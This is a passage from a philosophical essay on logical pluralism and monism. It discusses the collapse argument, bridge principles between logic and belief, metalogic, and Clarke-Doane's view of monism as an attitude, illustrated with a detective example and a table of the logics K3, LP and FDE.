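These norms avoid the collapse only if they apply to different people, or to the same person at different times. Suppose a mathematician is subject to both the intuitionistic norm and the classical norm against believing untruths. The classical norm never requires her to believe anything, so she can satisfy both by believing only what has a constructive proof, which is what the intuitionist recommends. If the classical norm also required her to believe known truths, the two would conflict over any theorem that has only a classical proof, much as in Evershed's argument. The norm for relevant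 logic is also limited, because it suits dialetheists but not relevant logicians like Restall, who think no sentence is both true and false.

### A separate bridge principle for each logic

Tajer accepts that logic is normative but rejects the collapse argument's assumption that the same bridge principle holds for every correct logic. Without this assumption, a weak logic can have a stricter principle than a strong one. For example, people might be required to believe what follows relevantly from their beliefs if they keep those beliefs, but merely permitted to believe what follows only classically.

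Both logics then guide reasoning. If the detective believes that the butler was at home and the gardener was out, she ought to believe that the gardener was out, because that follows relevantly. If she believes that the butler or the gardener did it and that the butler did not, she may conclude that the gardener did it, because that follows classically, but she may also leave the question open. Lenient principles for classical logic are also easier to defend against Harman, since its theorems no longer create obligations.

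Blake-Turner mentions in a footnote a similar option, where classical logic comes with an obligation and relevant logic with a reason about basing. Tajer objects that classical logic would still prevail. For both logics to matter, the strict principle has to go with the weaker one.

This reply fits best with the view that debates about logic are debates about bridge principles. If consequence is undefined and its implications are what matter, different legitimate notions of consequence may have different implications. But the pluralist has to show that the division is right, and disjunctive syllogism again makes this hard. A detective who believes both premises and refuses to take a view about the gardener seems as obtuse as Suky, who believed in the cat and the dog but not in both together. If the detective's refusal is a fault, the lenient principle for classical logic is too lenient. Stei's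 point about truth also applies, because the detective knows that disjunctive syllogism preserves truth in her situation, so a general norm about truth might require what the lenient principle only permits.

### A logic that answers only the modal question

On the argument for pluralism, one logic might be correct about what is possible and another about what to believe. If only one of them has a normative bridge principle, the logics seem unable to conflict. Take someone who holds that classical logic is correct for possibility and relevant logic for belief. The detective can still reason like this:

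1. Classical logic is correct about possibility, so necessarily, if the butler or the gardener did it and the butler did not, then the gardener did.
2. Whatever is necessary is actually the case. So if the butler or the gardener did it and the butler did not, then the gardener did.
3. The butler or the gardener did it, and the butler did not.
4. So the gardener did it.

She has used a fact about possibility to decide what to believe, and the last step is modus ponens, which is relevantly valid. So the classical answer to the modal question has guided her, and relevant logic has not limited what she can conclude.

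The argument depends on line 2 being a conditional. Suppose she knew only that it is impossible for the premises to be true while the conclusion is false. She would then know that either one of the premises is not true or the gardener did it, and she would need disjunctive syllogism to conclude that the gardener did it. So a pluralist who accepts only the impossibility form of the modal principle can resist this argument.

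The argument also shows less than a monist needs. People form beliefs using many necessities that are not logical, such as that water has to be H2O, and this does not make chemistry part of the one true logic. Read's standard, on which the better logic settles more questions about what is true, is also not enough to pick out a logic. Stei describes a relation on which an argument is valid if its conclusion is actually true or one of its premises is actually false. This relation would beat classical logic on Read's standard, because for any true premises it settles the truth of every conclusion. A monist has to appeal to necessity and form to exclude it, and a pluralist can then ask why preserving truth should be the only other thing that counts.

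The collapse argument also has a modal version, which Blake-Turner attributes to Bueno and Scott Shalkowski. On this version, necessity covers every kind of case, which leaves only a very weak logic. Beall and Restall can answer that necessity concerns only possible worlds.

The objection is not convincing when the logic for possibility is the weaker of the two. For example, validity for "actually" can be defined in two ways. Real-world validity guides beliefs about how things are, and the weaker general validity guides reasoning about how they could have been, so neither makes the other redundant. Stei's second condition then fails, because the two relations do not disagree about the same piece of reasoning.

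## Whether the result is pluralism about logic

The collapse argument applies only when two logics disagree about the same piece of reasoning, so a pluralist can avoid it by assigning each logic to a different question. But a monist can then accept both logics too. Someone who thinks that classical logic is the one true logic can agree that relevant logic correctly describes something else, such as what inconsistent beliefs commit people to. Monists already accept many logics as mathematical structures, and they can accept another useful one without giving up monism.

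### When two logics are rivals

Gillian Russell's pluralism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, shows how several logics can be correct without conflicting. Russell holds that consequence can relate sentences or the propositions they express, and that the two relations do not match. If a name contributes only its bearer to a proposition, then "Hesperus is Hesperus" and "Hesperus is Phosphorus" express the same proposition, which follows from itself. But the second sentence does not follow from the first. A monist can accept all of this, because a claim about propositions does not contradict a claim about sentences.

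On Stei's test, two logics with the same logical words are rivals if, when both are applied to the same area, at least one argument is valid in one and invalid in the other. The test concerns applied logics because a pure logic is only a mathematical structure, and doesn't determine which arguments are good until someone applies it to an area such as ordinary reasoning. Rivals in this sense need not contradict each other. The detective's inference is valid in only one of classical and relevant logic, but the two verdicts are compatible because Beall and Restall let "valid" mean something different in each.

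The test creates a difficulty for the argument that different logics answer different questions. If possibility and belief belong to one area, classical and relevant logic are rivals there, so one can ask which of them the detective should follow, and the collapse argument applies. If they are separate areas, the collapse argument does not apply, but the logics are no longer rivals. In *Disagreement About Logic From a Pluralist Perspective*, Stei (2020) considers whether Kaplan's distinction between character and content could help, with "valid" standing for different relations in different contexts. He rejects three ways of using it to show that equally correct logics can be rivals, and concludes that an interesting pluralism is "hard, if not impossible, to achieve". The word "I" illustrates the problem, since it stands for different people in different contexts without making rival accounts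 of any one person equally correct.

Pluralists could say that their view doesn't require the logics to be rivals, only that "valid" has several good meanings. A monist can answer that this ambiguity would be a fact about English, whereas the debate was about how many logics are correct. For this reason the encyclopedia, drawing on Matti Eklund, suggests that pluralism is often better understood as the claim that a logic must meet some goal to be correct, and that more than one logic meets it equally well. Monists can reject this claim, as Priest does, who thinks that the goal is to analyse reasoning and that only a paraconsistent logic meets it best.

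The argument from two questions does not establish pluralism about logic, because it describes two goals, each with one best logic. A monist can reply that only one of the goals belongs to logic. The pluralist then has to show that both questions are about logical consequence.

### Disputes about which notion to use

Hjortland (2019), in *Disagreement about logic*, argues that people can mean different things by "not" or "valid" and still have a real disagreement. He reconstructs the opposing argument, which goes back to Quine, as follows. Any dispute about a basic law of logic arises entirely from a disagreement about what the words in the law mean. Disputes of that kind are verbal, so disputes about basic laws are verbal.

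Most critics deny that these disputes arise entirely from differences in meaning. Vann McGee thinks that modus ponens has counterexamples, but as Williamson points out, McGee still understands the word "if" perfectly well. Other critics say that only some rules fix the meaning of a logical word, so people can dispute the remaining rules without changing what the word means. It is difficult to separate the two kinds of rules without being arbitrary.

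Hjortland instead shows that one can accept Quine's argument and still have something to argue about. In one of Quine's examples, a logician has simply swapped the laws for "and" with those for "or", so there is nothing to discuss except notation. Dummett, by contrast, thought that classical negation was a defective notion and that people should use the intuitionistic one instead. A classical logician who rejects this is not confused about words. Even Quine allowed that someone who gives up classical negation "may have his reasons". Eklund similarly distinguishes the question of which language we have from the question of which language we ought to have for theoretical purposes. He thinks the debate over pluralism is significant because of the second question.

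Scientists make choices of this kind too. Biologists replaced the everyday notion of a fish with notions better suited to classifying animals. Physicists found that everyday talk did not distinguish mass from weight. Tarski thought the everyday use of "consequence" was too vague and changeable for any definition to fit all of it, so on Hjortland's reading he was proposing a precise replacement.

Pluralists can use the same idea to explain their dispute with monists. In what philosophers call metalinguistic negotiation, people who seem to be arguing about a subject are really arguing about how to use a word. A monist and a pluralist might be negotiating over "valid", and this can matter a great deal if bridge principles link the word to how people should reason. Suppose both sides agree that nobody should fully believe the premises of a valid argument without fully believing its conclusion.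 Then a proposal to call disjunctive syllogism valid is also a proposal to criticize the detective for not fully believing the conclusion.

But the comparison with physics does not clearly favour pluralism. Physicists who separated mass from weight replaced one muddled notion with two clear ones, and did not conclude that there are two correct theories of mass. If everyday talk of consequence conflates a question about possibility with a question about belief, logicians could use a separate word for each, and both monists and pluralists could adopt the two words. They would still disagree about whether both words name kinds of logical consequence.

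A monist would find it harder to accept several equally good answers to one question. Stewart Shapiro and Roy Cook think of a logic as a simplified model of a language, like a scientist's model of a physical system. Different purposes then call for different logics. Someone studying vagueness may want values between true and false, while someone studying identity may be content with classical logic. A monist can accept that, but Cook adds that two logics might be better than all others for the same purpose, with neither better than the other. Explosion produced a tie of this kind, since dropping either disjunctive syllogism or the step from A to "A or B" satisfied a bridge principle equally well. Even in a tie, one could say that both logics are good and neither is correct.

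### One relation with several implications

Leaving consequence undefined does not produce a plurality either, because a single notion can have several implications. Field compares validity with chance, which bears on both confidence and frequency, but nobody infers that there is one kind of chance for belief and another for frequency.

A monist can even construct a single consequence relation with implications for both possibility and reasoning. Suppose that logic L satisfies the modal principle and logic M satisfies the normative one. Let an argument be valid in a third logic, N, exactly when it is valid in both L and M. Every argument valid in N is then valid in L and in M, so N satisfies both principles.

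If valid steps chain together in L and in M, they also chain together in N. But N is weak. If L is classical and M is the weaker relevant logic, N is just relevant logic, which leaves out disjunctive syllogism even though the detective's premises could not be true while the conclusion was false. The pluralist will say that N is not the best answer to the question about possibility. But most monists never expected logical consequence to include every necessary connection, since it does not include the one between water and H2O. They can say that N is the correct logic and that the other connections are necessary but not logical. The pluralist needs a further premise, that the best answer to each question deserves to be called a correct logic, and the decision to leave consequence undefined does not support it.

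### Field's pluralism about norms

Field defends a kind of pluralism, though Stei notes that Field does not explicitly adopt the label. His pluralism comes from a view about epistemic norms, which are policies for forming and revising beliefs. People can use their norms to assess other norms as well as the norms they are using. Someone who expects past patterns to continue can ask how well that policy has worked, and can compare it with counter-induction, the policy of expecting past patterns to break. When a norm does badly by its own standard, its users feel pressure to change it.

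Field thinks it makes no sense to call a norm correct or incorrect. Norms are only better or worse for achieving certain goals, and there may be no best one, because every norm might have a better one, or two norms might be tied or impossible to compare. He applies this to logics, which people can assess by how well they serve a goal such as resolving the liar paradox. Two logics might do this equally well, and he sees no goal-independent sense in which one of them would be uniquely correct.

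This pluralism is narrower than the one the argument from two questions is meant to support. It does not assign separate logics to possibility and belief, or count logics as correct merely because they are useful for something. But it avoids the worry about rivalry, because it allows two logics to be rivals with respect to a single goal without either being better. It depends on there being no further fact about which norms are best, so someone who thinks there is such a fact can accept Field's principle about credence and remain a monist.

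"Pluralism" is an awkward word for a situation in which there is an endless series of logics, each better than the last. No logic would then be best, so a view that counts only the best logic as correct would imply that none is correct, which is nihilism. Field does not have to accept that conclusion, since he no longer holds that a logic can be correct apart from any goal. But the possibility shows that someone can deny that there is a unique best logic without affirming that several are correct.

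### Consequence as a role

Someone who explains consequence by its implications for belief and possibility may have defined it after all. If we replace "logical consequence" with "the relation R" in all the accepted bridge principles, they describe a relation that never leads from a possible truth to a falsehood, limits what people should believe, and so on. One could then say that logical consequence is whatever relation fits this description.

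Commandeur's *Logical Functionalism* (2018) defends a view of this kind. It defines consequence by its role, just as a lock is anything that keeps a door shut until the right person opens it. The role consists of formality, normativity and necessity, and classical, intuitionistic and relevant consequence all fill it. Commandeur thinks that earlier forms of pluralism collapse because they cannot explain what their logics have in common without favouring the strongest or the weakest. On the functional view, the logics have the role in common, and there are several of them because different relations fill it.

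But if the three features are only conditions that every valid argument must meet, any relation weaker than one that fills the role also fills it, including the empty relation, and functionalism implies that far too many logics are correct. Counting only the relation that fills the role best would exclude the empty relation, but then more than one logic would be correct only if there were a tie. Commandeur also makes normativity relative to an epistemic goal. This makes the view resemble telic pluralism, so it has to answer Stei's objection that the detective's goals do not permit her to accept falsehoods.

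Field also talks of a role, but he describes what it is to regard an argument as valid, which is in large part to accept a constraint on belief. On the functional view, an argument is valid if a relation with a certain role holds between its premises and conclusion, so if three relations have that role, three logics are correct. Field's account gives us no such relations to count. People who regard different arguments as valid accept different constraints, and each can think that the other's are worse. His account of validity therefore leads to pluralism only when combined with his claim that there is no fact about which norms are best.

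Even if describing the role of validity amounts to defining it, disputes about logic do not become disputes about words. A dialetheist and a classical logician can accept the same account of that role and still disagree about whether classical consequence fits it, because they disagree about whether people may be confident of both the liar sentence and its negation. A definition by role is therefore compatible with the premise that no definition settles which logic is correct, from which the argument for pluralism starts. It does threaten the idea that validity is primitive in any interesting sense, but Field could accept the definition and give up little except his claim not to have defined validity.

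### The logic already in use

People who compare logics by their implications have to reason about them, and they need some logic for that. Someone might argue against explosion like this:

1. If explosion is valid, people with credence 0.9 in the liar sentence and 0.9 in its negation should have credence of at least 0.8 that the moon is made of cheese.
2. They should not.
3. So explosion is not valid.

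This argument uses modus tollens, the rule that allows inferring not-A from "if A then B" and not-B. If "if A then B" means "not-A or B", the rule is invalid in LP, because when A is only true and B is both true and false, the premises count as true and not-A does not. So a defender of LP who makes this argument uses a rule that LP rejects. They can answer that the sentences on lines 1 to 3 are not gluts, and that the rule is safe for such sentences. Applying a bridge principle also involves universal instantiation, to get from all valid arguments to a particular one, and then modus ponens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Suki Finn thinks that any logic for reasoning about logics must include both of these rules, which limits how far pluralism can go.

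Owen Griffiths and A. C. Paseau argue that pluralists cannot give a coherent account of their metalogic, the logic they use to discuss logics. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, their monist manifesto, *One True Logic*, takes a logic to be a formal language with a semantics and has an entirely model-theoretic outlook. That outlook is far from Field's, but their objection to pluralism does not depend on it.

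A pluralist might require arguments for pluralism to be valid in every correct logic. If many logics are correct, they share too few rules to support an interesting argument. If only a few are correct, because a logic must meet Beall and Restall's three conditions, they share more rules. But Griffiths and Paseau ask why those conditions should determine which logics are correct. Beall and Restall appeal to the tradition of writing about consequence, but if anything is settled in that tradition, it is that there is one correct logic. The pluralist could instead seek a separate argument for pluralism in each correct logic, but the weakest of them probably cannot support one.

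The remaining option is to choose a single logic for discussing logics and stay a pluralist about everything else. Griffiths and Paseau think that this is unstable. Suppose a pluralist counts K3 and LP as correct and reasons classically about sentences. LP does not allow inferring Q from P and "if P then Q", but the pluralist can take a detour:

1. P, so "P" is true.
2. If P then Q, so "if P then Q" is true.
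3. By classical reasoning about these truths, "Q" is true.
4. So Q.

Line 3 needs more than classical logic, however. It requires that when a conditional and its antecedent are true, the consequent is true too. A pluralist who believes in gluts will deny this, since a conditional in LP is both true and false when its antecedent is both and its consequent is only false.

Moving between a sentence and the claim that it is true causes trouble even without line 3. If P is a glut, "P" and "not-P" are both true, so it follows that P and not-P. The pluralist now has a contradiction in the language in which they reason classically, where a contradiction implies everything. They have to either restrict the steps that use "true" or stop reasoning classically about gluts. Griffiths and Paseau therefore seem right that the logic for discussing sentences cannot be independent of the logic of the sentences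 themselves.

The encyclopedia suggests a reply on which the metalogic varies as well. Someone who holds that sentences with empty names are gaps and that paradoxical sentences such as the liar are gluts needs first-degree entailment (FDE), which allows both, for a language that contains both kinds of sentence. FDE validates slightly fewer arguments than K3 and LP have in common. The argument from "A and not-A" to "B or not-B" is valid in K3, where the premise is never true, and in LP, where the conclusion always counts as true. It fails in FDE when A is a glut and B is a gap. This pluralist does not have to use FDE everywhere, because validity is relative to the language.

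| Language contains | Logic | Excluded middle | Disjunctive syllogism | Explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither empty names nor paradoxes | classical | valid | valid | valid |
| empty names only | K3 | invalid | valid | valid |
| paradoxes only | LP | valid | invalid | invalid |
| both | FDE | invalid | invalid | invalid |

The same table applies to reasoning about logics. A language for discussing names does not need to contain empty names. "Pegasus" names nothing, but putting it in quotation marks produces a name for the word, which does exist. Similarly, a proof about gluts can use a part of the language in which nobody can construct a paradox, so classical logic is correct for that proof. The logic used then differs in a principled way from the logic discussed, and pluralism applies to both.

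This answers the charge of incoherence, but a monist who accepts only FDE could adopt nearly all of it. The monist can say that disjunctive syllogism is invalid, because it fails for some sentences, and still use it wherever there are no paradoxes. Logicians call this recapture. For a language without paradoxes, the pluralist calls the inference valid and the monist calls it invalid but safe. They recommend the same inferences to the same people, so it is hard to see what they disagree about except the word "valid". Stei would not call this pluralism, because he reserves the term for views on which each correct logic applies everywhere. He counts views that tie validity to an area of discourse as a kind of relativism.

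The need for a logic already in use also raises the question of how anyone could know which logic is correct. Wright (2018), in *Logical Non-Cognitivism*, uses this question to challenge Quine's view that logic is supported by its contribution to successful science. Scientists test a theory by deriving a prediction from it and comparing that with what they observe. An observation that contradicts the prediction is a problem only if the prediction really follows from the theory. But the judgement that it follows will often be new, so successful science cannot yet have supported it. Similarly, an optometrist cannot use someone's answers both to test their eyes and to check which letters are on the chart.

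Comparing logics by their bridge principles involves the same kind of reliance, since rejecting explosion requires trusting the judgement that it leads to the absurd credence. Wright takes seriously the possibility that, strictly speaking, nobody knows that basic rules such as modus ponens are valid. People would then be relying on the rules without having found out that they are valid, but the rules would not be optional, and a monist could rely on them as readily as a pluralist.

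### Monism as an attitude

It is no easier to say what monists assert than what pluralists assert. Monists need a claim that nihilists deny, but a nihilist can agree that one logic is best for analysing certain electrical circuits and that people may safely use strong rules in ordinary cases. Clarke-Doane considers several readings of "there is one true logic" and argues that none states a fact that would matter both for what the world is like and for how to reason.

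The claim that there is one true logic could mean that a single logic matches what people mean by "valid". But another community could use the word for intuitionistic validity. Both relations exist if either does, so the only question left is which of them we mean, and the answer is a fact about us. One could make classical logic the one true logic in this sense by teaching children the classical truth tables. Clarke-Doane compares "valid" to "line". Euclidean lines and the lines of other geometries are equally good mathematical objects, and mathematicians say which they mean.

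Physicists can still ask which geometry describes space, because they can check whether light rays that start out parallel stay the same distance apart. Hilary Putnam once thought logic was similar. In quantum logic, a particle can have a definite momentum and be in one position or another, even though there is no position at which it has that momentum. This violates the distributive law, which lets us infer "(A and B) or (A and C)" from "A and (B or C)". Clarke-Doane replies that the quantum and classical consequence relations both exist, and that the quantum one is only more useful for modelling certain yes-or-no questions in physics. Nothing in the world corresponds to validity in the way that light rays correspond to lines.

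He adds that even an actual exception to the distributive law would show only that logics containing the law are incorrect, not which of the many remaining logics is correct. Similarly, conditional bridge principles can show that a logic is too strong but not that it is too weak.

Some philosophers think that one logic matches the structure of reality better than the others, much as "blue" matches it better than "bleen", an invented word that applies, roughly, to blue things up to some date and green things afterwards. Clarke-Doane doubts that this makes sense for logic. Even if it does, intuitionists could define a rival notion of matching reality on which intuitionistic logic is the best match, and we would still have to decide which notion to follow.

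His argument depends most on separating the question of what one ought to do from the question of what to do. Suppose "responsible", as English speakers use it, implies deserving retribution, so that "we ought to punish the responsible" is true in English. Someone can admit this and still oppose retribution, because they would rather use a different notion. Likewise, the detective might admit that, as she uses "valid" and "ought", she ought to infer that the gardener is guilty. Another community might use a similar word, "ought*", that goes with relevant validity. She still has to decide whether to do what she ought to do or what she ought* to do, and no fact about either word settles that.

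Saul Kripke finds it baffling when someone grants that an argument is perfectly correct and then asks whether to accept perfectly correct arguments. Clarke-Doane answers that of course one should accept them, but that this leaves open whether to do what one should. He argues that the two questions are separate because people sometimes seem to decide to do what they judge they ought not to do. Those who think that judging one ought to do something already involves deciding to do it will disagree. This separation is the most disputable step in his case. It is not specific to logic, and he accepts that it may apply equally to ethics, including the question of whether to kill one person to save five.

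Monism survives only as an attitude, something like approval of one way of inferring. The detective either concludes that the gardener did it or she does not, so Clarke-Doane thinks that pluralism "is not an option at the level of action". Priest similarly objects that she is either entitled to the conclusion or not, but Clarke-Doane's argument depends on what she does rather than on any fact about entitlement.

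Monism of this kind is compatible with much of what pluralists want. It requires one decision on each occasion, so someone may use classical logic to reason about what could have happened and relevant logic to reason about what a confused witness has committed himself to. It is also compatible with Field's claim that no fact makes one norm best. Field concludes that several logics may be equally good, and Clarke-Doane observes that a person still has to pick one.

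The reading fits the normative half of the argument from two questions better than the modal half. Field already treats a dispute over validity as a dispute about which constraints on belief to adopt, and adopting a constraint is an action. Whether the liar sentence and its negation are both true does not look like a question about what to do. Clarke-Doane can grant that it has a factual answer, since he distinguishes claims about truth from claims about validity. If both are true, explosion leads from truth to falsehood, and no logic that contains it is correct. But that would not settle whether to use LP, FDE or relevant logic, since all of them lack explosion.
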